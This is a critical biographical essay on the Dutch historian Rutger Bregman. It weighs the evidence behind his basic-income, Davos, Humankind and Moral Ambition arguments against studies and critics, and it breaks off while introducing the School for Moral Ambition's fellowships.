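# Rutger Bregman: Dutch historian, journalist and co-founder of the School for Moral Ambition

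## Education, journalism and Utopia for Realists (1988 to 2018)

Rutger Bregman (born 1988) is a Dutch historian and the author of *Utopia for Realists*, *Humankind* and *Moral Ambition*. He now campaigns on artificial intelligence and works with the School for Moral Ambition, a non-profit he co-founded to move professionals and students into work on neglected problems.

Bregman took a bachelor's degree in history at Utrecht University in 2009 and a master's in 2012, spending part of the master's at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Utrecht most likely awarded the master's, though some short biographies credit UCLA. His own web page, *Rutger Bregman is Historian and Author of 3 best sellers*, lists both as places where he studied. Utrecht University dates his history studies there from 2006 to 2012, and according to its alumni magazine, *Illuster* (2021), he completed the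 degree there in 2012. Neither Utrecht page mentions UCLA.

At 22, Bregman wanted a doctorate, a research post and eventually a professorship. Then, near the end of his bachelor's degree, he reread a paper of his that had earned a high mark and could not understand it. He decided to write only things he understood himself. His model was Maarten van Rossem, a Utrecht historian whose lectures made complicated subjects clear and often funny. Rejection also played a part. He says in History News Network's *Rutger Bregman on His Intellectual Journey and the Problems of the Speaking Circuit* that he sent jargon-heavy papers to academic journals and none were accepted. He still thinks universities leave too little room for generalists.

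After graduating, he spent a year at the national daily *de Volkskrant*, where he learned a lot but never quite fitted in. In September 2013 he joined De Correspondent, a new Dutch online journal funded by its members' subscriptions, with no advertising. He has called it his intellectual home, somewhere between a university and a newspaper, where he could ask academic questions without the pressure to publish in journals and write for a wide public without chasing the news. He stayed for ten years. One early article attacked what he called the PhD factory, and others dealt with free money, working hours and migration.

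By then he had published two history books. *Met de kennis van toen* (2012) looked at current problems in light of the past, and *De geschiedenis van de vooruitgang* (2013), a history of progress, won the Liberales prize for the best Dutch-language non-fiction book of its year.

### The book and its editions

*Utopia for Realists* grew out of the articles. De Correspondent published the Dutch original in 2014 as *Gratis geld voor iedereen* ("Free money for everyone") and the first English edition, translated by Elizabeth Manton, in 2016. Most English readers know the 2017 edition, published by Bloomsbury in Britain and Little, Brown in the United States, so sources give three different dates for the book. The book was Bregman's first in English and a New York Times bestseller, according to Prospect's *Rutger Bregman thinks our best days are ahead of us* (2024).

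*Utopia for Realists* proposes a universal basic income, a fifteen-hour workweek and open borders. Bregman complains that rich countries have become richer than any medieval peasant could have dreamed but have stopped imagining anything better. He wants the proposals to revive debate about what a better society would look like, and he also wants readers to take each one seriously as policy.

### Basic income and the Dauphin experiment

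A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to every citizen, with no means test and no conditions. Bregman's case for it starts from the claim that poverty leads to bad decisions more than the reverse. He relies on work by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir, whose research team found that sugar-cane farmers in India did markedly worse on cognitive tests before the harvest, when money was short, than the same farmers did after it. If this is right, budgeting courses and supervised job-hunting treat a symptom, and giving people money makes more sense. Bregman also argues that means-tested benefits penalise people for earning, and that a guaranteed income would let anyone turn down a bad job.

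The argument then relies heavily on one Canadian trial, the Manitoba Basic Annual Income Experiment, or Mincome, which the federal and provincial governments ran from 1974 to 1979. Of five North American experiments in that period, it was the only one with a "saturation site", a place where every family could take part. This was the farming town of Dauphin and the surrounding countryside, with about 10,000 people. According to Evelyn Forget's *The Town with No Poverty* (2011), a family with no other income received 60 per cent of Statistics Canada's low-income cut-off, and lost 50 cents of that for every dollar it earned. The full payment for a family of four was $4,800 a year, according to the Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Manitoba's Mincome experiment*. If the family earned $2,000, its payment fell to $3,800, for a total income of $5,800; at earnings of $9,600 the payment reached zero.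 About a third of Dauphin's families qualified at any one time, many for small sums. The Dominion, a Canadian news outlet, puts the number of families paid at about 1,000.

Mincome was a negative income tax, a top-up that shrinks as earnings rise, and it does not meet Bregman's definition of a basic income. It also did not abolish poverty, although the title of Forget's paper suggests that it did. A family living on the payment alone was 40 per cent below the official poverty line. To get above the line with the top-up, a family had to earn 80 per cent of that amount itself. The people who gained most were those ordinary welfare left out, such as the working poor, the elderly and single men. Farmers also gained some insurance against a bad harvest.

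The research money ran out before anyone had studied the town. Payments rose with inflation but the budget did not, the staff stopped collecting data after two years, and new governments in Ottawa and Manitoba had no interest in continuing. When Forget, a health economist at the University of Manitoba, looked for the results, she found 1,800 boxes in the archives and no database for Dauphin. She instead used records from Manitoba's public health insurance, which covered almost every hospital stay and doctor's visit since 1970. She matched each person who had lived in Dauphin continuously from 1974 to 1978 with three similar people from comparable parts of the province.

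In the published version, Forget reports that hospitalisation fell by 8.5 per cent relative to the comparison group, particularly for accidents, injuries and mental health. More teenagers stayed on into grade 12, the last year of high school. Birth weights did not improve. She found no increase in births or family break-up, both of which critics of guaranteed incomes had feared.

This evidence is suggestive, but much weaker than Bregman makes it sound. Privacy rules kept Forget from seeing who had received money, so her result covers the whole town, where most families were getting nothing at any given moment. She suggests that the guarantee reassured even people who never claimed it, as fire insurance does, and that neighbours influenced one another. Both explanations are plausible, but she could not test them with her data.

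Timing is a worse problem. David Green, an economist at the University of British Columbia, reanalysed her figures in *A Reanalysis of 'The Town with No Poverty'* (2021). He found that Dauphin's hospital use was already falling towards the comparison group's before the payments started, fast enough to close the gap by about 1980 without the experiment. The largest relative drops came after the payments had stopped. Once Green allowed for the existing trend, hospital use in Dauphin rose by about 5 per cent during the Mincome years. Forget stands by her conclusion in *A Reanalysis of "The Town with No Poverty": A Reply* (2022). She argues that the advance announcement of Mincome distorted the figures for 1974 and 1975, on which Green depends heavily, and that he makes doubtful assumptions about rural hospitals. I doubt the data can settle the disagreement, because there was only one town and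 a few years of records from before the payments.

If Green is right, the people of Dauphin were not necessarily worse off, since a secure income lets people take time off for treatment they have postponed. But a basic income would then be less likely to partly pay for itself through lower hospital bills.

*Utopia for Realists* reports very small effects on work, with total hours falling by 1 per cent for men, 3 per cent for married women and 5 per cent for unmarried women. Those figures come from Mincome's other site, Winnipeg, where researchers selected families at random. In Dauphin, the town whose story Bregman tells, Calnitsky and Latner (2017) found that labour market participation fell by 11.3 percentage points. That drop is not trivial, although participation and hours are different measures.

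Alongside Dauphin, Bregman presents President Richard Nixon's Family Assistance Plan as a basic income that the United States almost adopted. Nixon proposed the plan in 1969, and it would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no income. The House of Representatives passed it in 1970, but the Senate did not. The plan covered only families with children, its payments shrank as they earned more, and most adults in them were expected to register for work or training, so it was even further from Bregman's definition of a basic income than Mincome was.

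### A modern test

A randomised trial avoids most of Dauphin's difficulties because recipients are chosen at random. Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* (2024) describes the largest such study in the United States, run by OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's Sam Altman launched. The study enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or modest household incomes in Illinois and Texas. A randomly selected 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payments raised household income by about 40 per cent.

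Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that labour market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points and recipients worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar received, the household's other income dropped by about 28 cents. Most of the freed time went into leisure. The researchers looked for benefits such as better jobs, new businesses or more degrees, and found no significant overall gain in any. Wellbeing rose in the first year and then returned to the level of the control group.

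The health results were similar. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found large but short-lived reductions in stress and hunger, and no improvement in physical health. Recipients went to hospital more often, which fits Green's account of Dauphin better than Forget's. The results for parenting were somewhat better. According to OpenResearch, parents who got the money spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

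On this evidence, Bregman is right that free money does not make people give up work. Hours worked fell by a moderate 5 to 6 per cent, and Vivalt and colleagues note that several smaller American programmes produced no measurable drop in employment. His stronger claim, that cash leads to lasting gains in health and prospects, is poorly supported. Although the trial is a much better test than Mincome, it paid poorer adults for three years rather than guaranteeing payments to a whole country for life, and people may plan differently around money that they know will end.

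### Fewer hours, fewer borders

Bregman would count that extra leisure as a gain, though economists usually count it as a cost, because his second proposal is that people in rich countries should work far less. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards would be four to eight times higher and people would work fifteen hours a week. He was about right about living standards, but people still work far longer than he predicted. The working week shrank for decades, but Bregman says that from around the 1980s rich countries used their growth to consume more instead of working less. He made Keynes's fifteen-hour week a political goal, and took it up again in 2026. He argues that shorter hours would reduce stress, accidents and emissions, and would spread paid work more evenly between people who have too much and people who have none.

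Cutting the working week from 40 hours to 15 would remove more than 60 per cent of working time, and no likely gain in output per hour would make up for the lost income. Besides, if people wanted to trade pay for time, more of them would already have done so. Bregman answers that Henry Ford's five-day week and the six-hour day at Kellogg's, the cereal maker, showed that rested workers get more done. He also denies that individuals are free to choose shorter hours. Employers pay for training and insurance per head, so one person on overtime costs less than two part-timers. Governments would have to change those incentives and shorten the week step by step, trading future pay rises for time.

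The point about incentives is the stronger part of the reply. Ford and Kellogg cut long working weeks to something near today's length, which is little evidence that a fifteen-hour week would work. The OpenResearch participants' income rose by 40 per cent, but they cut their working week by only an hour or two, so money alone will not get anyone to the fifteen hours Keynes predicted.

Bregman's proposal for open borders drew less attention than his proposal for free money, though by his own figures open borders would bring by far the largest gain. He argues that where people are born affects their income more than anything they do. An American, he writes, earns nearly three times as much as a Bolivian of the same age, sex and skill for the same work. He cites estimates that letting people move freely to where their labour is worth more would increase gross world product by between 67 and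 147 per cent.

Those estimates assume that rich countries would stay as productive as they are after a huge inflow of people. The Harvard economist George Borjas objects that wages are high in rich countries partly because of their institutions and the trust between their citizens, and that if mass migration weakened those, the gains could shrink or vanish. Bregman accepts that unchecked migration would damage social cohesion and says that borders should not open overnight. He proposes opening them gradually and attaching conditions where voters are worried, such as withholding benefits until a newcomer has paid a certain amount in tax. He argues that even a small increase in migration would do more for the world's poor than foreign aid does.

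I think that position is sensible, but it is a case for *more* migration, and the spectacular figures apply to a policy he does not recommend for now.

### The TED talk

Bregman had already argued for basic income at a local, independently organised TEDx event. In April 2017 he made the case at the main TED conference in a talk called "Poverty Isn't a Lack of Character; It's a Lack of Cash". The talk went viral, bringing the stories of the sugar-cane farmers and Forget's boxes to a world audience. According to Bregman's website, TED's curator, Chris Anderson, picked it as one of the ten best of the year. In the talk, Bregman put the cost of ending poverty in the United States at $175 billion a year, about a quarter of the military budget. That was the estimated net cost of a negative income tax on the Canadian model, which tops up only the incomes of those below the poverty line. A payment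 to every citizen would require far more tax revenue up front.

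## The Davos remarks and Humankind (2019 to 2022)

Bregman wants the rich to supply that revenue, and he became famous for telling them so in person. On 25 January 2019 he joined a panel called "The Cost of Inequality" at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, which brings business and political leaders to the Swiss resort of Davos. TIME's *Davos Panel on Inequality Becomes Discussion About the Very Rich* (2019) lists the other members: Winnie Byanyima, head of the charity Oxfam International; the primatologist Jane Goodall; Alicia Bárcena Ibarra, who ran the UN's economic commission for Latin America; and Shamina Singh of the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. Edward Felsenthal, the magazine's editor-in-chief, moderated the panel.

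Bregman had decided what to say only the night before. He told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (*‘You have a wallet, right?’*, 2019) that he had been to a small session on tax avoidance where Ireland's finance minister explained at length that the country was no longer a tax haven. Bastian Obermayer, the German reporter who had received the Panama Papers, waited about 40 minutes to speak.

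The left-wing American blog Daily Kos published a long transcript of Bregman's remarks. He said he found his first Davos bewildering because 1,500 private jets had flown in so that people could hear David Attenborough talk about how the planet is being wrecked. He said speakers used the language of justice and equality, but almost none mentioned tax avoidance. He compared it to a firefighters' conference where "no one's allowed to speak about water". He told the audience to stop talking about philanthropy and start talking about taxes, and dismissed everything else as "bullshit". TIME quotes him as complaining about tax evasion, which is a crime, but in the transcript he says avoidance, which is usually legal.

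During audience questions, Ken Goldman, a former chief financial officer of Yahoo, called the panel one-sided. He said that American unemployment was the lowest ever and that poverty had fallen around the world, and he asked what could reduce inequality apart from taxes. Byanyima gave the reply that people remember. She said Goldman was "counting the wrong things". According to the Cape Breton Spectator's *Guess What Just Happened in Davos?* (2019), she described American poultry workers who wore nappies because they had no toilet breaks, and taxi drivers in Nairobi who shared a rented room between three and slept in turns.

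Goldman was right about global poverty, but American unemployment had been lower before, including in 1953, when it fell to 2.5 per cent under a top income tax rate of 92 per cent. Byanyima's examples are good evidence that having a job is not enough, but they do not show whether higher taxes would improve such jobs, which the speakers did not discuss.

Bregman noticed little reaction in the room, but by the time he got home Twitter users had shared the video more than 20,000 times. On the Forum's website, Cann (2019) wrote that Bregman's answer had merit, but that there was more to solving inequality.

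### What rich Americans paid under Eisenhower

Two days before the panel, the computer billionaire Michael Dell challenged an audience to name a country where a top marginal tax rate of 70 per cent had worked. On the panel, Bregman named the United States under President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, when the top rate was 91 per cent and the top estate tax was above 70 per cent.

Bregman quoted the statutory rates correctly. Official figures in FRED's *U.S. Individual Income Tax* put the top rate at 92 per cent in 1953, Eisenhower's first year, and 91 per cent from 1954 to 1963. The estate tax peaked at 77 per cent. But the top income tax rate applied only to income above $200,000, or about $2 million in today's money. Fewer than 10,000 households earned that much, according to Greenberg's *Taxes on the Rich Were Not That Much Higher in the 1950s*, from the Tax Foundation, a think tank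 that generally favours lower taxes. Congress also taxed capital gains at a lower rate, so the rich had good reason to take their income in that form.

Economists therefore look at the effective rate, the share of total income that people pay in tax. Greenberg uses estimates by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists who are sympathetic to high taxes on the rich. York uses their estimates too in *Income Taxes on the Top 0.1 Percent Weren’t Much Higher*, also written for the Tax Foundation.

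| Group of American households | Taxes counted | 1950s average | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | All | 42.0% | 36.4% |
| Top 0.1 per cent | All | 50.6% | 39.8% |
| Top 0.01 per cent | All | 55.3% | 40.8% |
| Top 0.1 per cent | Income tax only | 21.0% | 20.7% |

So the very rich did pay more in the 1950s, but far less than 91 per cent. Hardly any of the difference came from income tax, the tax Bregman was talking about. Most came from taxes on company profits, which these estimates attribute to shareholders. Other researchers get different results. Auten and Splinter (2018) estimate that the top 1 per cent's effective income tax rate rose from 14 to 24 per cent between 1960 and 2015. The Tax Policy Center estimates that it fell from about 40 to 25 per cent, but its figures start in 1945, when wartime rates were near their peak.

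Steinbaum (2017), in *Effective Progressive Tax Rates in the 1950s*, objects that the comparison misses the super-rich. He argues that with a 91 per cent rate there was little point in bargaining for a giant salary, so few people were as rich as today's super-rich, and they do not show up in the data. This would be a serious argument for high rates if the aim were to limit inequality. It helps Bregman's case less, because he told the panel that he wanted the money to pay for a green transition, and a tax that stops people earning high incomes raises little from them.

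Bregman later told ICIJ that the old rates "worked perfectly well". Growth in the 1950s averaged just over 4 per cent a year, but the tax historian Thorndike (2012) points out in *Soak-the-Rich Republicans?* that it was uneven, boosted by the Korean War and interrupted by two recessions. The decade is good evidence that an economy can grow with a very high top rate on the books, but nobody has tested what happens when the rich actually pay that rate.

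His complaint about billionaires does not depend on the 1950s. Balkir, Saez and colleagues estimate in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* that roughly the 400 richest Americans paid 24 per cent of their income in all taxes from 2018 to 2020, compared with 30 per cent for the whole population. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes their method.

### The Tucker Carlson interview

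Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host who had begun to criticise elites himself, liked the Davos speech and invited Bregman on to his show. They recorded the interview in February 2019. Bregman proposed higher taxes on the wealthy and then turned on his host. He said that the Murdoch family, which controls Fox, wanted its presenters to blame immigrants instead of discussing tax avoidance, and that Carlson had taken "dirty money" from Cato, where he had been a fellow. He called him "a millionaire funded by billionaires". (Rupert Murdoch had at least seen the other side of the argument: Jacobin's *Hopeful Altruism Is No Substitute for Radical Politics* (2020) recalls a photograph of him on a Caribbean beach two months earlier, holding *Utopia for Realists*.)

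Carlson called Bregman a moron with a "tiny brain", swore at him and did not broadcast the interview. A producer said Bregman had come to deliver calculated insults. Bregman had made his own recording but, according to the Irish Times profile *He took down the elite at Davos*, hesitated to release it because he did not want to encourage that kind of shouting match. He eventually gave it to the online outlet NowThis, which published it on 20 February, and millions of people watched it.

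Carlson apologised on air for the swearing but said he had meant it, and that no manager at Fox had ever told him what to think. Bregman had no evidence that any had. He made a better argument afterwards, when, according to HuffPost, he wished he had quoted Noam Chomsky's reply to a journalist in a similar position. Chomsky had told the journalist that he no doubt believed what he was saying, but would not have had the job if he believed something else.

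### The thesis of *Humankind*

Meanwhile, Bregman was finishing a much more good-natured book, *De meeste mensen deugen* ("Most people are decent"), which De Correspondent published in September 2019. The English translation, *Humankind: A Hopeful History*, followed in 2020. The book won a Dutch readers' prize and has appeared in more than 30 languages.

In *Humankind*, Bregman argues against what the primatologist Frans de Waal named veneer theory, the view that civilisation is a thin layer over a selfish and violent human nature. He thinks this view is false and harmful. If we believe most people are bad, he argues, we treat them accordingly and bring out the worst in them. Managers check up on staff who would have worked anyway, and prisons turn out hardened criminals. He prefers institutions that assume good faith, such as Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-care organisation whose nurses run their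 own teams, and Norway's relatively humane prisons. He told ICIJ that basic income rests on the same trust.

The second claim does not depend on the first. Trusting people might improve their behaviour even if they were, on average, only moderately decent. It might also work with nurses but not with people filing tax returns.

Bregman explains human decency with the self-domestication hypothesis, which holds that friendlier humans had more surviving children than aggressive ones over many generations, so the species tamed itself much as breeders tamed the dog. The best-known evidence comes from Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations the foxes wagged their tails, and some developed floppy ears and other puppyish features. Humans also have flatter faces and smaller brows than their ancestors, and Bregman calls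 us *Homo puppy*.

The self-domestication hypothesis is respectable but unproven. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that Canadian fur farmers had already bred for decades, so some of the changes may be older than his experiment. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham accepts self-domestication, but in his account it happened because groups of men killed violent bullies. He argues that this made humans less hot-tempered but very good at planned violence. Bregman concedes part of this, accepting that the warmth people feel for their own group also makes them suspicious of outsiders.

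### Six boys on 'Ata

In William Golding's novel *Lord of the Flies* (1954), British schoolboys stranded on an island turn to savagery and murder. Readers have often taken the story as a truth about human nature. Bregman looked for a real case and found one in Tonga, in the South Pacific. In June 1965 six boys, aged 13 to 16 in his telling, took a fishing boat without asking, to escape their boarding school in the capital. A storm wrecked the sail and rudder, and they drifted for eight days to 'Ata, a rocky uninhabited island. They stayed for 15 months, until Peter Warner, an Australian sailor, found them in September 1966.

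The boys had worked in pairs on a rota, tended a garden, stored rainwater in hollowed-out tree trunks and kept a fire burning throughout. When two quarrelled, each went off to cool down. One boy broke his leg, and the others set it so well that a doctor later found it had healed perfectly.

Nobody seriously disputes the main facts, because Warner and several of the boys later told the story themselves. But the case is weak evidence about human nature. The six boys were friends who shared a faith and had the practical skills of island life, while Golding imagined a larger group, many of them strangers and some much younger. People also tell stories about castaways who come home more often than about those who do not. The case does show that Golding's outcome is not inevitable, which has some value because so many people have treated his novel as a lesson in psychology.

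Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist, charges that Bregman's version leaves out colonialism. Bregman does mention that a slave ship carried off the island's people in 1863, but only briefly, and he simplifies what happened. The raiders took about 144 people, and Tonga's king moved the remaining 200 or so to another island for their safety. The boys lived partly on taro, bananas and chickens descended from those the villagers had left behind. Bregman also tells much of the story through Warner, a wealthy Australian, and compares it with an English novel. A version that began with Tonga would have covered more of how the boys' upbringing taught them to share food and settle quarrels. That would make the story less universal and weaker support for a claim about all of humanity.

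### The Stanford Prison Experiment

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo built a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners. He planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days. Guards had humiliated prisoners and deprived them of sleep, and some prisoners seemed to be breaking down. For decades textbooks repeated Zimbardo's conclusion that ordinary people who are given power over others become cruel without anyone telling them to.

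Bregman answers that someone did tell them to. He relies on the French researcher Thibault Le Texier, who went through the archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). Before the experiment began, Zimbardo had told the guards to make prisoners feel powerless. His student assistant David Jaffe, who played the warden, pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. Many of the rules came from a smaller mock prison that Jaffe had already run, and the guards thought of themselves as the researchers' helpers.

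Zimbardo replied that he had banned physical violence and that real prison officers come under far more pressure than his guards did. That may be so, but then his experiment was about what people do under pressure from their superiors, and Bregman is right to reject Zimbardo's claim that cruelty arose by itself.

Bregman's argument is weaker when it turns to the experiment he offers in its place. In 2001 the psychologists Alex Haslam and Steve Reicher ran a similar prison study with the BBC and did not coach the guards. The guards were uneasy with their power, the prisoners broke out, and everyone agreed to live as a commune. Bregman describes this as very dull television, which suits his argument. But in their 2006 account, Haslam and Reicher report that the commune soon began to fail. Some members planned to take over and impose a harsher regime than the first, and others were losing the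 will to resist, so the researchers ended the study early. They concluded that tyranny becomes attractive when groups fail, a view that differs from Zimbardo's and does not fully match Bregman's.

### Milgram's obedience studies

Bregman has said that he hoped to demolish Stanley Milgram's work too, but could not. In experiments that began at Yale University in 1961, Milgram told volunteers they were helping with research on memory. Whenever a man in the next room gave a wrong answer, they had to press a switch to give him an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the first published version, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts. Milgram connected this with the Holocaust, and the usual lesson is that ordinary people will do terrible things if someone in authority tells them to.

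*Humankind* keeps the main result but changes the explanation. Bregman notes that many volunteers argued, sweated and tried to stop. He argues that they did harm because they wanted to do good, rather than because they were blindly following orders. In his account, they trusted the experimenter and thought they were contributing to science.

Later research partly supports this. Haslam and Reicher, who call it "engaged followership", found that many of Milgram's volunteers said afterwards they were glad to have helped. In a study published in 2009, Jerry Burger repeated the procedure up to 150 volts, and nobody continued after the sternest instruction, which told them they had no choice. An appeal to the needs of the experiment worked better than a direct order. Obedience also varied widely across Milgram's own versions, and fell to almost nothing when two experimenters disagreed. Some volunteers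 suspected a trick, and a 2020 analysis of Milgram's records found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

The finding still holds. In Burger's study, 70 per cent of participants were willing to continue past 150 volts, as were 90 per cent in a similar Polish study from 2017. Bregman's explanation may well be the best available, but it is not especially comforting, because decent people who can be persuaded to torture someone for a good cause are still dangerous.

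### Prehistoric violence and the wider criticism

To defend his claim that decency is natural, Bregman also addresses evidence that early humans often killed one another. The psychologist Steven Pinker estimated from 21 archaeological sites that violence caused about 15 per cent of prehistoric deaths. Bregman sides with the anthropologist Brian Ferguson, who showed that Pinker's list included duplicates and unusually violent places. He also cites a survey of nearly 3,000 skeletons from before farming, which found few signs of war. He argues that war began when people settled down and acquired property to fight over.

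Pinker's figure probably was too high. But Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan more than 13,000 years old, is evidence against a peaceful past. When researchers re-examined 61 skeletons from the site in 2021, they found injuries on 41, some of them healed, which suggests repeated raids. Bregman could answer that these people lived by the Nile and may have been partly settled. In a broader 2016 study, José María Gómez and colleagues estimated that lethal violence caused about 2 per cent of deaths when our species began, far below Pinker's number but several times the average for mammals. This evidence suggests that humans were neither especially peaceful nor constantly at war, but the record before farming is too sparse to justify either side's confidence.

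Critics have found other places in the book where Bregman takes a fair correction too far. The Flemish philosopher Braeckman (2020), in *Is de mens van nature goed?*, admires Bregman's range but says he uses many anecdotes alongside the science. Braeckman also wonders what being decent means and whether everyone is capable of it. Simon Burgers, who teaches critical thinking in The Hague, accuses Bregman of cherry-picking and circular reasoning. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith objects that Bregman slides between describing how people are and saying how we ought to see them.

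Some good systematic evidence supports Bregman's view. He cites a study of security-camera footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, in which at least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten public conflicts. Nobody had picked those cases because they ended well, so they are more useful as evidence than any number of stories like that of the castaways.

Steven Poole, reviewing the book in *The Guardian*, raised the harder problem that Bregman does not explain the Nazi leaders. Bregman's account of the Holocaust works best for followers. He says that soldiers fought on out of loyalty to their comrades and that officials convinced themselves they were doing good. He adds that power tends to make people shameless, which may explain why leaders behave worse than the rest of us, but not why these leaders wanted to murder millions. The thesis that *most* people are decent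 can be true despite a few such men, but it is less useful for designing institutions, which have to work for the majority and also keep the exceptions away from power.

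## Moral Ambition and the School for Moral Ambition (2023 to 2026)

After *Humankind*, Bregman began to worry that a hopeful view of people could make readers complacent. He told podcast hosts Ashtari and McElhone, in *On Moral Ambition with Rutger Bregman*, that he had spent a decade in the "awareness industry", writing articles and books and hoping other people would do the actual work. His main example was tax avoidance by the rich. Many people on the left and the right had come to dislike it since his Davos remarks, but he saw little progress against it.

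Bregman was meant to be writing a book about the great moral campaigners, starting with the abolitionists, but what he read about them changed his plans. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk (2025), in *Rutger Bregman on How to Live a Moral Life*, that abolitionists in most countries achieved very little. He said the Dutch cared about their own purity and the French wrote long essays. He thinks Britain's movement succeeded partly because entrepreneurs led it. Ten of the twelve founders of its anti-slave-trade society had built companies. They were also pragmatic. When they discovered that about a fifth of the white sailors on slaving voyages died, they took that figure to the prime minister, William Pitt, because it moved politicians who had been unmoved by the suffering of Africans.

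The sailors are a good example of choosing an argument to suit the audience. The point about entrepreneurs is weaker. Nine of the twelve founders were also Quakers, so their religion may explain as much as their business experience. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, decades before Britain did, after enslaved people in what is now Haiti had risen up, though Napoleon restored it in 1802. Anita Naidu, a humanitarian worker and engineer who once advised Bregman's organisation, complains in *How Elites Rebrand Power as Virtue* (CounterPunch, 2025) that he leaves out the Haitian Revolution and makes a white Englishman, Thomas Clarkson, the face of abolition.

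### The argument of *Moral Ambition*

The book that came out of this reading was published in Dutch in March 2024 and immediately topped the Dutch bestseller list, according to Jacobin's *Rich and Successful Enough to Be Moral* (2025). The English editions followed in April and May 2025. Bregman uses "moral ambition" to mean combining a high achiever's drive with the aim of solving a serious problem for others. He writes that a career lasts about 2,000 working weeks, and that many of the most capable people spend theirs on pointless or harmful work.

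Bregman criticises ambitious people without much idealism, who disappear into what a friend of his calls the Bermuda Triangle of consultancy, finance and corporate law. He also criticises "noble losers", people with the right opinions who would rather keep their hands clean than get results. He contrasts both with small, committed groups that won. His favourite modern example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, who persuaded elite law graduates to work for him in Washington in the late 1960s and 1970s. According to Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative, Bregman told an audience at the university that a third of Harvard Law School applied at one point, and he credits Nader's group with a part in more than two dozen federal laws. Publishers Weekly's review of *Moral Ambition* highlights another of his examples, the animal rights activist Leah Garcés, who teamed up with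 a chicken farmer to expose factory farming.

These cases show that small groups can change the law, but not how often they do, because equally committed groups that failed rarely get into books. Mounk raised the more uncomfortable objection that his own grandparents had great courage and moral ambition and devoted both to communism.

Bregman answered that people should start with problems about which hardly anyone disagrees. His examples are malaria, which kills 600,000 people a year, and the tobacco industry, since he has never met anyone who thinks it does good work. The harder question is usually how to solve such problems, so he advises humility and quick feedback. He cites fair trade as a warning, because he says economists have found that the extra money mostly ends up with middlemen. This advice is sensible and works well for tobacco. Bregman puts factory farming in the same category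 because television producers can never find anyone to defend it in a debate, but the advice works less well there because most people still buy the products and farmers vote.

Reviewers liked the book's impatience with empty gestures more than its theory. Oxford Political Review's *‘Moral Ambition’ Is Too Ambitious, and Not Ambitious Enough* (2025) praised Bregman for showing that individuals can make a difference, but objected that he never explains what the "moral" part consists of and hardly mentions government or democracy. The reviewer for Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, welcomed his attack on purity tests but objected to his claim that winning is a moral duty. Jacobin's reviewer called the book shallow self-help.

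The premise about wasted talent also needs more support than it gets. Bregman's organisation often repeats that 58 per cent of Harvard's 2022 graduates went into consulting, finance or technology. This figure groups software engineers with management consultants, and a graduate's industry is a poor guide to what the work is worth.

### How close this is to effective altruism

Much of this resembles effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Jacobin points out that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a similar appeal in a 2016 book.

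The tests for choosing a problem are almost identical. Bregman wants problems that are sizable, solvable and sorely overlooked. Effective altruists look for scale, tractability and neglectedness, and they sometimes write the three as a product:

good done per extra euro = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra euro)

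The intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per euro. The last factor explains the interest in overlooked problems. An extra €1 million raises the resources of a €10 million field by 10 per cent, but those of a €1 billion field by only 0.1 per cent. Jan-Willem van Putten applies the same reasoning to farming in *Europe’s biggest policy fights need more than politicians*. The EU spent more than €50 billion on agricultural subsidies in 2024, and the groups trying to reform them have a fraction of the industry's resources, so one more capable advocate should make a large difference.

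In 2021 Bregman pledged to give away at least 10 per cent of his income, the usual commitment among effective altruists. He borrows the idea of an expanding moral circle from Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire the movement. Like many of its members, he regards factory farming as one of the great wrongs of the present.

Bregman departs from effective altruism mainly in style and method. He says he is no moral philosopher and relies on common sense and the history of past campaigns. He wants about 20 per cent guilt and 80 per cent enthusiasm. He is more interested in lobbying and legislation than in donations, and he has taken up taxing the rich, which has never been a typical effective altruist cause.

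In practice, moral ambition and effective altruism overlap heavily. Van Putten, Bregman and their colleagues have promoted Founding to Give, a programme run by the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, whose participants start technology companies and pledge at least half of their personal proceeds above $900,000 to effective charities. This is very close to "earning to give", the effective altruist idea of making money to donate it. Bregman and his colleagues receive funding from Coefficient Giving, which is also the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, according to that charity's *Our donors*. Moral ambition looks more like a political branch of effective altruism with a wider audience than a rival to it.

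### The School and its programmes

Bregman and his colleagues began planning the School for Moral Ambition in the summer of 2023 and launched it in the Netherlands in 2024, together with the book. The School's *A movement of ambitious idealists* names five founders: Bregman, the designer Harald Dunnink, the former banker Julia van Boven, the former consultant van Putten and the entrepreneur Ruben Timmerman. Some of the School's older pages leave out Timmerman. Bregman no longer sits on the board. He gives the School all his earnings from the book and paid talks about it, roughly €1.75 million so far.

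The School for Moral Ambition introduced itself with billboards in the Dutch financial district that read, "If you're so talented, why do you work here?" (Ainsworth, 2024, *How do we get talented people out of a ‘bullshit job’*, Devex).

The main programme is the career fellowship, for people with at least five years' work experience. The terms below come from the School for Moral Ambition's *Career Fellowships* and *Frequently Asked Questions*.

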